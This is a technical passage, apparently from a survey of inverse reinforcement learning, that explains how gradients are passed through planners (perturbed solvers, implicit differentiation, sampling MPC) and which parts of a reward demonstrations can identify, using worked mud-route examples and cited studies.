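A learner that compares whole routes instead of single actions encounters the zero derivative again. One solution is to relax the planner, replacing it with a smooth approximation. *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization* (Vlastelica, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) instead keeps the exact planner and changes the backward pass. A network takes two successive frames of a game and predicts a cost for each position at each time step. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the lowest-cost route. Because the costs vary with time, the planner can avoid moving obstacles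 without including them in its state. The error is the Hamming distance, the number of entries in which the planned route and the expert's differ.

The backward pass has four steps:

1. Differentiate the error as if each position could be partly on the route. This gives −1 for positions that the expert visited and +1 for the others.
2. Multiply these numbers by a constant $\lambda$ and add them to the costs.
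3. Run Dijkstra's algorithm again.
4. Subtract the old route from the new one, divide by $\lambda$, and use the result as the gradient.

Suppose $c = 1$, so the planner returns the lane, but the expert took the main road. With $\lambda = 1$, the cost of each lane block rises from 1 to 2 and the cost of each main-road block falls to 0, so the second run returns the main road. The gradient is then −1 for each lane block and +1 for each main-road block, and gradient descent makes the lane more expensive and the main road cheaper. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the altered costs total 2.2 for the lane and 2.7 for the main road, so the second run returns the lane again and the gradient is zero. In this example, $\lambda$ must be above 0.2 to give a nonzero gradient.

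The true error is flat except where the route changes, where it jumps. The method returns the exact gradient of a different function, which joins the flat pieces with straight slopes. A larger $\lambda$ makes the slopes longer, so the learner gets a nonzero gradient further from each jump, but the function follows the true error less closely.

Comparing routes this way also discards information about probabilities. With main-road costs held at 1 and $\lambda = 1$, training on the courier's ten trips moves $c$ to 1.5, where the routes tie. It would also move there if six or nine of the trips had used the main road. Vlastelica and colleagues add a margin during training that artificially raises the cost of the expert's route and lowers the cost of the alternatives. This pushes the estimate past the tie, much as in maximum margin planning. The method therefore seems better suited to reproducing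 a consistent expert's routes than to measuring how strongly an inconsistent expert prefers one route over another.

### Differentiating the conditions for an optimal plan

Cars and robot arms have continuous states and controls, so the planner has no natural grid to sweep or graph to search. Many of these systems use MPC, which solves a constrained optimisation problem each time it plans:

$$\min_{x,u}\ \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \ell_\theta(x_t,u_t) + \ell^N_\theta(x_N) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1} = f(x_t,u_t), \quad g(x_t,u_t) \le 0$$

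The function $\ell_\theta$ is the cost of each step, $\ell^N_\theta$ is the cost of the final state, $f$ is the dynamics and $g$ expresses limits such as the maximum steering angle. The first state $x_0$ is the robot's current state. The parameters $\theta$ are typically weights, for example on distance from the lane centre and on harsh braking.

A solver may take tens of iterations to find the plan. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *A Differential Dynamic Programming Framework for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that unrolling all of them to compute gradients takes prohibitive memory and time. Implicit differentiation skips the iterations and differentiates the equations that the finished plan satisfies.

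The optimality conditions for a constrained problem are called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. They give each constraint a number, called a multiplier, that measures how much the total cost would fall if the constraint were loosened slightly. The plan must satisfy the dynamics and limits, and no small permitted change may lower its cost. The multiplier of a limit must also be zero unless the plan is exactly at that limit, in which case the limit "binds".

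Let $w$ contain the plan and the multipliers, and write the conditions as $F(w,\theta) = 0$. When $\theta$ changes slightly, $w$ has to change in a way that keeps $F$ at zero:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w}\frac{dw}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} = 0 \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dw}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial w}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

The implicit function theorem guarantees this result if the matrix $\partial F/\partial w$ is non-singular, meaning that it has an inverse. The learner doesn't have to compute the inverse or the full derivative. It can solve one linear system for a vector $a$ and read off the gradient:

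$$\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top} a = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}, \qquad \frac{dL}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} a$$

A single solve is enough however many parameters there are.

Unrolling and implicit differentiation both involve solving a linear system for multipliers. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (Tao, Tong and Tan, 2026) shows that backpropagation does this with one multiplier for every intermediate value in the program. For an unrolled planner, the system therefore covers all the iterations, whereas implicit differentiation needs equations only for the final plan.

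For example, a planner might choose one acceleration $u$ to minimise $\frac{1}{2}\theta(u-2)^2 + \frac{1}{2}u^2$, which balances reaching a target of 2 against effort. The best $u$ satisfies $F = \theta(u-2) + u = 0$, so $u = 2\theta/(\theta+1)$. At $\theta = 1$ the plan is $u = 1$, with $\partial F/\partial u = 2$ and $\partial F/\partial\theta = -1$. Implicit differentiation then gives $du/d\theta = -(\partial F/\partial\theta)/(\partial F/\partial u) = 0.5$. If the expert accelerated at 1.2, the learner should raise $\theta$ because the derivative is positive, and the plan matches the expert at $\theta = 1.5$.

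With an added limit of $u \le 1.5$, the plan reaches it at $\theta = 3$ and stays there for every larger $\theta$. The derivative is 0.125 just below 3, zero above it, and undefined at 3.

Zhang, Schwan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM*, explain what goes wrong at such a point. The plan sits exactly at the limit but the multiplier is still zero, which makes the matrix singular. In general, the matrix is non-singular if:

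- the constraints that bind are independent of one another,
- the cost curves upwards in every direction they allow, and
- each limit that binds has a positive multiplier.

The usual remedy is a log barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the plan approaches a limit. In the example, this adds $-\kappa \log(1.5 - u)$ to the cost. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the plan at $\theta = 3$ becomes $u = 1.34$ instead of 1.5, and its derivative is a well-defined 0.08. The barrier makes the gradient smooth but slightly changes the planner being differentiated.

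Zhang and colleagues show how smoothing can help with a similar problem, in which the planner pushes a mass towards a target for six steps with limited force. They used gradient descent to tune the weight on tracking the target. With hard limits or weak smoothing, learning stalled where the set of binding limits changed. With enough smoothing, gradient descent reached the best weight, 1.1, from starting values of both 0.1 and 10. The tuning minimized the cost of the resulting plan rather than a mismatch with an expert, but it used the same derivative of the planner.

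### How well do differentiable controllers recover costs?

Cao and colleagues plan with differential dynamic programming, which alternates between two passes. The backward pass approximates the cost-to-go at each time step by a quadratic function, and the forward pass simulates the improved plan. To get the gradient, they treat $\theta$ as an extra part of the state that never changes. One more backward and forward pass then gives the derivative of every state and control with respect to $\theta$, in time that grows only linearly with the length of the plan. The cost-to-go's matrix of second derivatives with respect to the controls must be invertible at every step, which is their version of the non-singularity condition. In simulations of a cart-pole, a robot arm, a quadrotor and a rocket, the gradients matched those from an established method almost exactly.

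An accurate gradient doesn't help if the loss is wrong. Methods that differentiate through a planner commonly minimise the squared distance between the planned and recorded trajectories. This treats the expert as planning once and never adjusting, whereas most experts correct for disturbances along the way.

Cao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step example. An expert uses two pushes to bring a position towards zero, and the true weight on position is 1. Starting at position 1, the expert pushes by −0.6, aiming for 0.4. If a gust leaves the position at 0.5, the expert's second push is −0.25. Fitting the planned trajectory to this record gives a weight of about 0.67, because the fit treats the gust's effect as a weaker preference for being near zero. In this example, the bias would average out over many demonstrations if the gusts had no preferred direction and did not depend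 on the position.

The proposed alternative is to compare each recorded action with the planner's response to the recorded state. This recovers the weight of 1 exactly in this case. However, the learner needs third derivatives of the cost and dynamics instead of only second derivatives.

In *TurboMPC*, Bravo-Palacios, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could recover a larger cost function using an MPC solver of the same name, which runs entirely on a graphics processor and uses implicit differentiation. The cost function had 18 weights and came from a simulated expert that keeps a Unitree G1 humanoid robot standing. They used 100 demonstrations and ran the learner from 20 random starting points, with initial weights between 0.5 and 12. After 1,000 gradient steps, the median distance between the learned and true weights was 0.59, a typical error of about 0.14 per weight. The distance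 was below 1.0 in 19 of the 20 runs.

This is good evidence that the gradients are accurate enough to find the right weights. But the test was favourable, because the expert was an MPC controller with the same dynamics and form of cost as the learner, which wouldn't be guaranteed with a human expert.

The paper's headline speedups are up to 15 times over acados, a leading CPU solver, and 58 times over mpc.pytorch, which runs on GPUs. These were measured with a loose stopping tolerance of $10^{-3}$. Bravo-Palacios and colleagues recommend that tolerance for deployment, where accurate gradients don't matter, and $10^{-5}$ for learning. At the tighter tolerance, with plans of 160 steps, the backward pass was 9.4 times faster than with mpc.pytorch. The speedup over acados was about twofold for large batches or long plans, and acados was still fastest on a single problem.

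The solver's tolerance matters because implicit differentiation assumes that the optimality conditions hold. If the solver stops early, they hold only approximately, and the formula gives the derivative of neither the optimal plan nor the one the solver returned. Unrolling doesn't have this problem, because it differentiates the steps the planner ran.

Reusing the solver's matrix factors can also distort the gradient. The solver factorises a large matrix to find the plan, and the gradient equation involves a similar matrix, so reusing the factors avoids another slow factorisation. But they may come from an earlier iteration or include terms that the solver added for stability, so using them directly can solve the wrong equation. *RapidDOC* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the old factors only for a first guess, then refines that guess until the relative mismatch between the two sides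 of the correct equation is below $10^{-6}$. The error in the gradient can still be larger than this, because a nearly singular matrix amplifies the mismatch.

Zhu and colleagues learned five or six cost weights from demonstrations on three simulated tasks. The learning curves closely followed those from three existing tools, but the backward pass took 0.13 to 0.79 milliseconds per planning step, compared with 2.1 to 4.0 with the existing tools. They also learned four weights for a small physical vehicle driving a figure of eight. Its median tracking error fell from 22.75 to 6.09 centimetres, although they made only three runs before learning and two after.

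### Planning without differentiating the planner

All of these controllers need smooth dynamics and a solver that converges. Sampling planners need neither, because they simulate many candidate plans and favour the ones that score well. Han and colleagues' Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning (MPAIL) uses a sampling planner without differentiating through it.

The reward comes from a discriminator, the classifier used in adversarial imitation. Given a state and the next state, it estimates the probability $D$ that the pair came from the expert. The reward is the log-odds, $r = \log D - \log(1-D)$, which is positive for pairs that look like the expert's.

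The planner is model predictive path integral control (MPPI). It samples action sequences near its previous plan and simulates each one with a model of the dynamics. It scores each sequence by summing the discriminator's rewards and a learned estimate of the final state's value. Each sequence gets a weight proportional to the exponential of its score divided by a temperature, and the new plan is the weighted average of the sequences. If three sequences begin by steering −10°, 0° and +10° and score 0, 1 and 2, their weights at a temperature of 1 are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the new plan begins with a turn of about +5.8°.

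Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the planner in the environment and record the pairs of states it visits.
2. Update the discriminator so that it distinguishes these pairs better from the expert's.
3. Update the value function so that it better predicts the rewards that the agent went on to collect.

There is no policy network to train because the planner finds a new plan at every step.

The discriminator update treats the recorded pairs as fixed data, so no gradient passes through the planner. Planning is still in the loop, because the planner's behaviour under the current reward supplies the data that corrects that reward. This is visible in the direction of the discriminator's update:

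$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[(1-D)\,\nabla_\theta r\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[D\,\nabla_\theta r\big]$$

The update raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the planner goes. When the discriminator can't distinguish the two and $D$ is one half everywhere, the update is half the difference between the expert's average reward gradient and the planner's, which has the same form as the maximum-entropy gradient. If the reward is too high on a shortcut the expert never used, the planner will take the shortcut and the next update will lower the reward there.

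Collecting this data requires acting in the real environment or a simulator throughout training, whereas the methods above can learn from recorded demonstrations and a model. The advantage is that the planner's model can be quite rough. In a simulated driving task, Han and colleagues planned with a simple bicycle model that ignored slipping and suspension, while the discriminator learned from the movements that occurred in the simulator. The planner looked at most 3 metres ahead, but the goal was about 14 metres from the start, so the learned value function had to guide it most of the way. The sampling planner in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, described earlier, uses learned dynamics instead of a bicycle model.

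### Choosing between the mechanisms

| Mechanism | Memory | Main computing cost | What the gradient describes | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled value iteration | Grows with map size and number of rounds | Every cell in every round, forwards and backwards | The planner as run, including the effect of too few rounds | Small grids, including ones with random outcomes or learned dynamics |
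| A* subgradient | The search results and one path per action | One search over part of the map | The exact planner, except at ties | Known maps with deterministic moves and non-negative costs |
| Perturbed solver | Two routes and the costs | Two runs of the solver | A sloped version of the true error, which depends on $\lambda$ | Deterministic route problems that compare whole routes |
| Implicit differentiation | The final plan and one linear system | One linear solve after planning | The converged plan, or a smoothed version if the solver uses a barrier | Continuous control with smooth dynamics |
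| Discriminator with a sampling planner | No record of the planner's computation | Many simulated plans per action, plus new experience | The discriminator's error only | Continuous control with a rough model or no recorded actions |

The published speeds can't be combined into a single ranking because they come from different tasks and hardware and sometimes measure different things. The type of problem usually narrows the choice to one or two mechanisms anyway.

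When both unrolling and implicit differentiation are possible, the choice between them depends on how the planner will run after training. If it will run to convergence, implicit differentiation gives the right gradient with much less memory. If it will always stop after a fixed number of iterations, unrolling fits the reward to that truncated planner. The learned reward may then partly compensate for the planner's errors, which would make it a less reliable description of what the expert wanted.

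## Which parts of a reward can demonstrations determine?

Many rewards can fit the expert's behaviour equally well, even if the planner is exact, the learner knows the dynamics, the expert chooses actions just as the learner assumes, and demonstrations are unlimited. With unlimited demonstrations, the 80% detour rate in the mud example would be the true rate instead of an estimate from ten trips. Identifiability is the degree to which unlimited demonstrations would determine the reward.

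### Rewards that explain nothing

As Ng and Russell noted, a reward of zero everywhere fits any optimal expert, because it makes every policy optimal. In a process that never ends, so does any other constant reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) mention another uninformative solution, which gives a bonus for the expert's action in each state and nothing for other actions. If the bonus is the same in every state, the expert's policy is the only optimal one, but the reward contains no information beyond that policy.

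Assuming that the expert follows soft values rules out the constant rewards. In the mud example, zero costs would predict an even split between the routes, which doesn't match the observed 80%. The assumption does not rule out the copies, one of which, the logarithm of the expert's policy, is the starting point of GenPQR.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping changes when the agent receives reward without changing which behaviour is best. It starts from any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and replaces the reward $R$ with

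$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent receives a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and pays it back on leaving.

To prove that this leaves behaviour unchanged, let $Q$ and $V$ solve the soft value equations for $R$. For $R'$, try $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ and $V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s)$. Averaging over next states, the right-hand side of the first equation becomes

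$$R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') - \Phi(s')] = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

so the first equation holds. The second holds because subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from every action's value lowers their log-sum-exp by $\Phi(s)$. With $\gamma < 1$ the equations have only one solution, so this is it. The policy depends only on $Q' - V'$, which equals $Q - V$, so the policy stays the same. The proof also works with a hard maximum, because subtracting the same number from every action's value doesn't change which action is best.

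A constant potential $k$ adds $(\gamma - 1)k$ to every reward, so when $\gamma < 1$, adding a constant to the reward is a special case of shaping.

### What one environment identifies

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that, for a soft-optimal expert in one environment, shaping accounts for all of the remaining ambiguity. With a temperature of 1, every reward that produces the policy $\pi$ has the form

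$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $V$ can be any function of the state, and each choice gives exactly one reward, whose soft values are $V$. Choosing $V = 0$ gives the reward $\log \pi$, and any other choice gives $\log \pi$ shaped with the potential $\Phi = -V$.

On a grid of 100 cells with four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each cell must sum to 1. This leaves 100 undetermined, one for each cell. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the problem to the action values, which add the immediate reward to the value of what follows. The expert's choices show how these sums compare, but not how much of each comes from the immediate reward.

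The mud example has the same ambiguity once the cost of a road cell, $c$, is also unknown. The detour costs $3c$, and the 80% share tells the learner only that $m - 3c = \ln 4 \approx 1.386$. Every row of this table fits equally well:

| Road cost $c$ | Mud cost $m$ | Predicted mud share, three-cell detour | Predicted mud share, five-cell detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 2.886 | 0.200 | 0.405 |
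| 1 | 4.386 | 0.200 | 0.649 |
| 2 | 7.386 | 0.200 | 0.932 |

Shaping converts one row into another. We can get from $c = 0.5$ to $c = 1$ with a potential equal to 0.5 times the number of road cells left on the detour, which is 1.5 at the start and 0 at the goal. This lowers the reward for each road cell by 0.5 and for the mud by 1.5, so the total reward for both routes falls by 1.5. On the longer map, the same changes lower the total by 2.5 for the detour but only 1.5 for the mud route, so the predictions differ.

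### How the ambiguity depends on the expert

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives how ambiguous the reward remains under the common expert models. It finds that a Boltzmann-rational expert leaves exactly the same ambiguity as a soft-optimal expert, even though the two can behave differently under the same reward. Demonstrations from either expert determine how the reward ranks every policy in the environment where the expert acted, so the ambiguity is harmless if the learner plans only there.

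Skalse and Abate also allow the reward to depend on the outcome of an action, which adds a second kind of ambiguity. In the earlier example, mud carries no penalty half the time and a penalty of 10 when the agent gets stuck. Its average penalty is 5, so a soft-optimal expert treats it just like mud that always carries a penalty of 5. The learner can move reward between outcomes without changing the predictions as long as the average stays the same. But if better tyres reduce the chance of getting stuck to 10%, the average penalty for the first kind of mud falls to 1, while the penalty for the second remains 5. If the alternative is a detour with a penalty of 3, the model predicts that 88% of experts cross the first kind and 12% cross the second.

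An optimal expert reveals much less. If it always takes the three-cell detour and $c = 1$, the learner knows only that the penalty for crossing the mud is at least 3. The penalty could be 4 or 40, and an optimal expert facing a five-cell detour would cross the mud if it were 4 but avoid it if it were 40. In general, the learner can choose any value function and then make the rejected actions arbitrarily bad, as long as the expert's actions remain the best.

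An optimal expert's demonstrations also don't rank the alternatives it never takes. If the expert always takes the first of three routes, the demonstrations don't show which one to take when the first is closed. A soft-optimal expert sometimes takes the other two, and their relative frequency shows how they compare. If an optimal expert never takes one of several equally good actions, the learner can't distinguish that action from a worse one. Skalse and Abate show that the demonstrations may then not even determine which policies are optimal.

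### Directions without curvature

This ambiguity also appears in the shape of the loss. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the negative log-likelihood is the soft value of the starting state plus a term linear in the weights. The linear term has no curvature, so the curvature of the loss comes entirely from the soft value.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) uses this curvature to measure how much information an environment provides about the reward. A small change to the weights in a direction of high curvature has a large effect on the expert's policy, so a few demonstrations are enough to detect it. If the curvature is zero, the change has no effect on the policy and no number of demonstrations can detect it.

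In the mud example, the soft value at the start is

$$V(m,c) = \log\left(e^{-m} + e^{-3c}\right)$$

When $m$ alone changes, the second derivative of this function is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, the product of the two routes' shares. If $c$ is known, the standard error of $m$ after $N$ trips is therefore about $1/\sqrt{0.16N}$, or 0.79 after ten trips and 0.08 after a thousand. But if $m$ rises by $3t$ and $c$ by $t$, the soft value falls by exactly $3t$. This change is linear in $t$, so the curvature is zero in this direction, which is also the direction that connects the rows of the table.

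Villin and colleagues identify two sources of zero curvature: potential shaping and changes to the reward in states the expert cannot reach. For example, if a bridge is behind a locked gate, demonstrations cannot determine the reward for reaching it.

With a hard maximum, the value at the start is the larger of $-m$ and $-3c$. This function consists of two planes that meet in a crease where $m = 3c$, so its curvature is zero everywhere else. An optimal expert's demonstrations therefore reveal which side of the crease the costs are on, but not how far they are from it.

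### Adding a second environment

Information from different environments adds up, so a direction remains undetermined only if its curvature is zero in all of them. On the map with the five-cell detour, the zero-curvature direction increases $m$ by 5 for every 1 added to $c$, compared with 3 on the other map, so no direction has zero curvature on both.

Suppose that 64.9% of experts cross the mud on the longer map. Then $m - 5c = -0.614$, and subtracting this from $m - 3c = 1.386$ gives $2c = 2$, so $c = 1$ and $m = 4.386$. The demonstrations also determine the additive constant in the costs. Because these trips end, adding the same amount to the cost of every cell makes longer routes relatively worse, which the learner can detect.

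In a process that never ends, adding a constant has no effect on behaviour, so identifying the reward up to a constant is the best the learner can do. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that two sufficiently different environments are enough for this, but their condition was hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. Both experts have the same reward, so the formula for one environment must give the same answer for each of them:

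$$\log \pi_1 + V_1 - \gamma_1 P_1 V_1 = \log \pi_2 + V_2 - \gamma_2 P_2 V_2$$

This is one linear equation for every state and action, and the unknowns are the two value functions, with $2|S|$ entries between them. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P_1^{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P_2^{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P_1^{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 P_2^{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

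where $P_i^{a}$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The rank is the number of independent equations, and the missing 1 is the constant. With three environments, the required rank is $3|S| - 1$.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same condition geometrically. In each environment, the reward changes that amount to shaping form a linear subspace with one dimension per state. The condition holds when the two environments' subspaces share only the constants. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of potentials. Identification fails if shaping a reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce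 the same new reward.

The condition seems easy to satisfy in simple simulations. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was 35, as required, every time. The condition also held on a grid of 100 cells when moves went to a random neighbour 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other. On the same grid, two experts in a single environment were enough when they had different discount factors, because they weighted future rewards differently. A single expert who adapts to a changing environment can also replace several experts, so a courier's trips before and after roadworks would count as demonstrations from two environments.

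In one common case, demonstrations cannot determine the reward, no matter how many environments they come from. Suppose part of the state changes independently of everything else, as the weather does, and the true reward includes a bonus for sunny days. This bonus adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it never affects a choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is then unidentifiable even if the weather follows different patterns in different environments. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent cannot control the weather.

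### When two environments are barely enough

A rank condition either holds or fails, so it doesn't show how many demonstrations the learner needs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example with two states, where the expert prefers the second. In one environment the actions have no effect, and in the other a single action in a single state has a tiny effect. The rank condition holds however small this effect is. But the experts act almost at random in both environments, so a reward with the opposite sign, which is higher in the first state, fits their behavior almost perfectly. If the learner uses this reward in an environment where actions have a large effect, it will head for the wrong state.

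The mud example shows how the choice of the second map affects precision. Suppose the true costs are $c = 1$ and $m = 4.386$, and the learner sees a thousand trips on the original map and a thousand on a second one:

| Detour on the second map | Share crossing the mud there | Approximate standard error of $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cells | 0.405 | 0.10 |
| 5 cells | 0.649 | 0.05 |
| 7 cells | 0.932 | 0.04 |
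| 10 cells | 0.996 | 0.08 |

All four maps meet the requirement for identification. The four-cell detour is less useful because it is so similar to the original. The ten-cell detour is very different, but so few experts take it that their choices provide little information about its reward.

An environment can be useful even if the expert fails in it. In experiments by Villin and colleagues, a learner that could choose among mazes often picked ones whose goals were out of reach. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the reachable cells were equally rewarding.

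The calculation for two environments also assumes that the experts share one reward. Suppose the people on the five-cell map have the same road cost of 1 but dislike mud slightly more, with $m = 5.386$, so only 40.5% of them cross it. A learner that treats both groups as the same expert infers $c = 0.5$ and $m = 2.886$. These values fit the data perfectly, even though both costs are far too low for either group.

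### Fixing the reward by assumption

Sometimes there is no second environment. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been high and have varied little. Economists who wanted to predict the effect of lower taxes had to estimate people's preferences from choices made under high taxes. Here the learner has to narrow down the reward with assumptions, and the accuracy of its predictions depends on those assumptions.

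**Rewards that depend only on the state.** If the reward doesn't depend on the action, it cancels when the learner compares two actions in the same state:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a_0 \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a_0)\big]\,V(s')$$

The expert's choices then reveal differences in value between the states that the actions lead to. When moves are deterministic, the learner knows the difference in value between any two states that the expert can reach in one step from the same state. If chains of such pairs connect every state to every other, the learner knows all the values up to a constant, and the reward follows. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for deterministic moves. They also clarify a 2018 result by Fu, Luo and Levine, which did not state precisely what the actions have to be able to do.

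A chessboard where every action moves the agent to a neighbouring square fails the test. Every choice is between squares of the same colour, so no link connects black to white. The learner could add 1 to the reward of every black square and subtract $1/\gamma$ from every white one without changing any of the agent's choices. Letting the agent stay put fixes this, because it can then choose between a black square and a white one.

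This assumption excludes penalties for things like fuel use or harsh braking, which depend on what the agent does. The learner can partly check the assumption. The equation above has to hold for every state and action with only one unknown value per state, so most policies don't fit any state-only reward. If the expert's policy doesn't fit one, the assumption is wrong, but a fit doesn't prove it right.

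Demonstrations can determine more of a reward when it depends on **a limited set of features**. The mud example assumes that every road cell costs the same. Without this assumption, the second map wouldn't help, because its two extra cells could have any cost. The same assumption can make a single map sufficient. If the original map had a third route of five road cells, the ratio between the shares of the two road routes would be $e^{2c}$, which determines $c$. The share of the mud route would then determine $m$.

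Rolland and colleagues show the effect of restricting the reward to a few features in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The firm's productivity changes independently of its decisions, so the full reward can't be identified. With 400 states, identification would require a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. When they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of three features (sales, existing capital and new investment), it became exactly identifiable, with no unknown constant, because no weighted sum of those features is constant. The weights would be misleading if the firm also cared about something the features leave out, such as avoiding layoffs.

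A known deadline can help identify the reward, because an expert who has to finish by a fixed time behaves differently as it approaches. At the last step, only the immediate reward and the known reward for the final state matter, whereas earlier choices also depend on what comes later. Comparing choices at different times can therefore separate immediate from future rewards, much as a second environment does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that this can identify the reward up to a constant. For example, a horizon of $d + 1$ steps is enough if moves are deterministic and the expert can stay put at the start and reach every state from there in at most $d$ moves. The learner has to assume that the reward doesn't change over time, and it needs many separate trips to learn how the policy changes.

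**A policy with zero expected reward.** The GenPQR normalisation with $g = 0$ assumes that the reference policy $\mu$ has an expected reward of zero in every state. It always gives a unique answer, and Skalse and Abate use the same construction to compare rewards. Starting from any reward that fits, they shape it with the value function of the reference policy:

$$\bar{R}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\mu}(s')\big] - V^{\mu}(s)$$

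The average of $\bar{R}$ over the reference policy's actions is zero in every state. Two rewards that differ only by shaping give the same $\bar{R}$, so the learner can start from either one.

A unique answer can still be wrong, as with GenPQR's anchor action. Zero might be a reasonable reward for doing nothing if a person can stay at home at no cost. In the mud example, however, choosing a reference policy that always takes the detour amounts to assuming that road cells have zero cost. The learner then gets $c = 0$ and $m = 1.386$, the first row of the table of costs, and its prediction for the longer detour is no better than a behavioural clone's.

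## What happens to the reward when the planner is wrong or is learned too?

If the planner makes mistakes, the learner adjusts the reward to compensate, so the learned reward mixes the expert's preferences with corrections for the planner's mistakes. Learning the planner as well makes the reward even more ambiguous, unless the learner has other information about how the expert plans.

### Rewards that compensate for the planner

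In the mud example, an exact planner gives a mud cost of $m = 4.386$ when road cells cost 1. A planner that looks only two steps ahead misses one of the detour's three cells, so the estimate drops by 1 to $m = 3.386$. Stopping value iteration early lowered the estimate for the courier's lane in the same way. The lower estimate fits the demonstrations equally well, so the problem doesn't show up in the training error.

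The problem appears when someone gives the learned reward to an exact planner:

| Steps the learner's planner looks ahead | Learned mud cost $m$ | Exact planner's mud share, three-cell detour | Exact planner's mud share, five-cell detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.386 | 0.649 | 0.932 |
| 2 | 3.386 | 0.405 | 0.834 |
| 3 or more | 4.386 | 0.200 | 0.649 |

With the reward learned using the two-step planner, the exact planner predicts mud with probability 0.405 on the original map, where experts chose it 0.2 of the time. On the five-cell map it predicts 0.834, while the true share is 0.649. The two-step planner counts only two cells of the detour, so with the same reward it predicts 0.2 on both maps, which fits the original map but not the five-cell one.

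The wrong reward can also make a robot choose a worse route. A four-cell detour has a total penalty of 4, which is less than the mud's 4.386. But a robot that plans exactly with the wrong value, $m = 3.386$, crosses the mud and gets 0.386 less reward per trip than the detour would give.

Errors in the dynamics have a similar effect. Suppose mud carries no penalty unless the agent gets stuck, which happens half the time. The ten trips then imply a penalty of 8.77 for getting stuck, because half of that is 4.386. If the learner's dynamics wrongly put the chance of getting stuck at a quarter, it would estimate the penalty at 17.54. If an engineer later corrects the dynamics but keeps the reward, the average penalty for mud doubles to 8.77, and the planner predicts that only 0.3% of experts cross it. Correcting the dynamics makes the predictions worse because the learned reward had compensated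 for the old error.

The same compensation explains the very negative rewards that a VIN learns at obstacles, because its planner treats walls as passable. Tamar and colleagues describe this as "appropriately shaping the reward". (This is not potential shaping, which would leave the best route unchanged.)

For example, suppose a wall blocks one cell of a two-cell route, so the expert takes a six-cell route around it. If each open cell has a reward of −1, a planner that ignores walls predicts the expert's route only if the blocked cell has a reward below −5, even though the expert may avoid that cell only because of the wall. If the wall has a door that a new robot can open, a planner using this reward will still send the robot the long way round.

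The VIN experiments tested whether the network could act well and, unlike IRL, did not take the transitions as known, so this was not a failure by their standards. Anyone who wants to read a VIN's internal reward as the expert's preferences therefore needs a separate reason to trust the planner learned with it.

### Why the planner cannot be completely free

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer if it makes no assumptions about the planner. They define a planner as any function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it includes all the expert's skills and biases. They also assume that the learner knows the expert's entire policy, so a shortage of data cannot explain a failure to infer the reward.

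Their first result is that every reward fits the expert's policy if the planner can be chosen freely. The proof pairs an arbitrary reward with a planner that ignores it and always returns that policy.

The obvious response is that such a planner is absurd and the learner should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest available:

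- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always returns the expert's policy.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the expert does in each state and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is the negative of the previous one, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these needs only a description of the policy and a few lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because any explanation must contain enough information to produce the policy.

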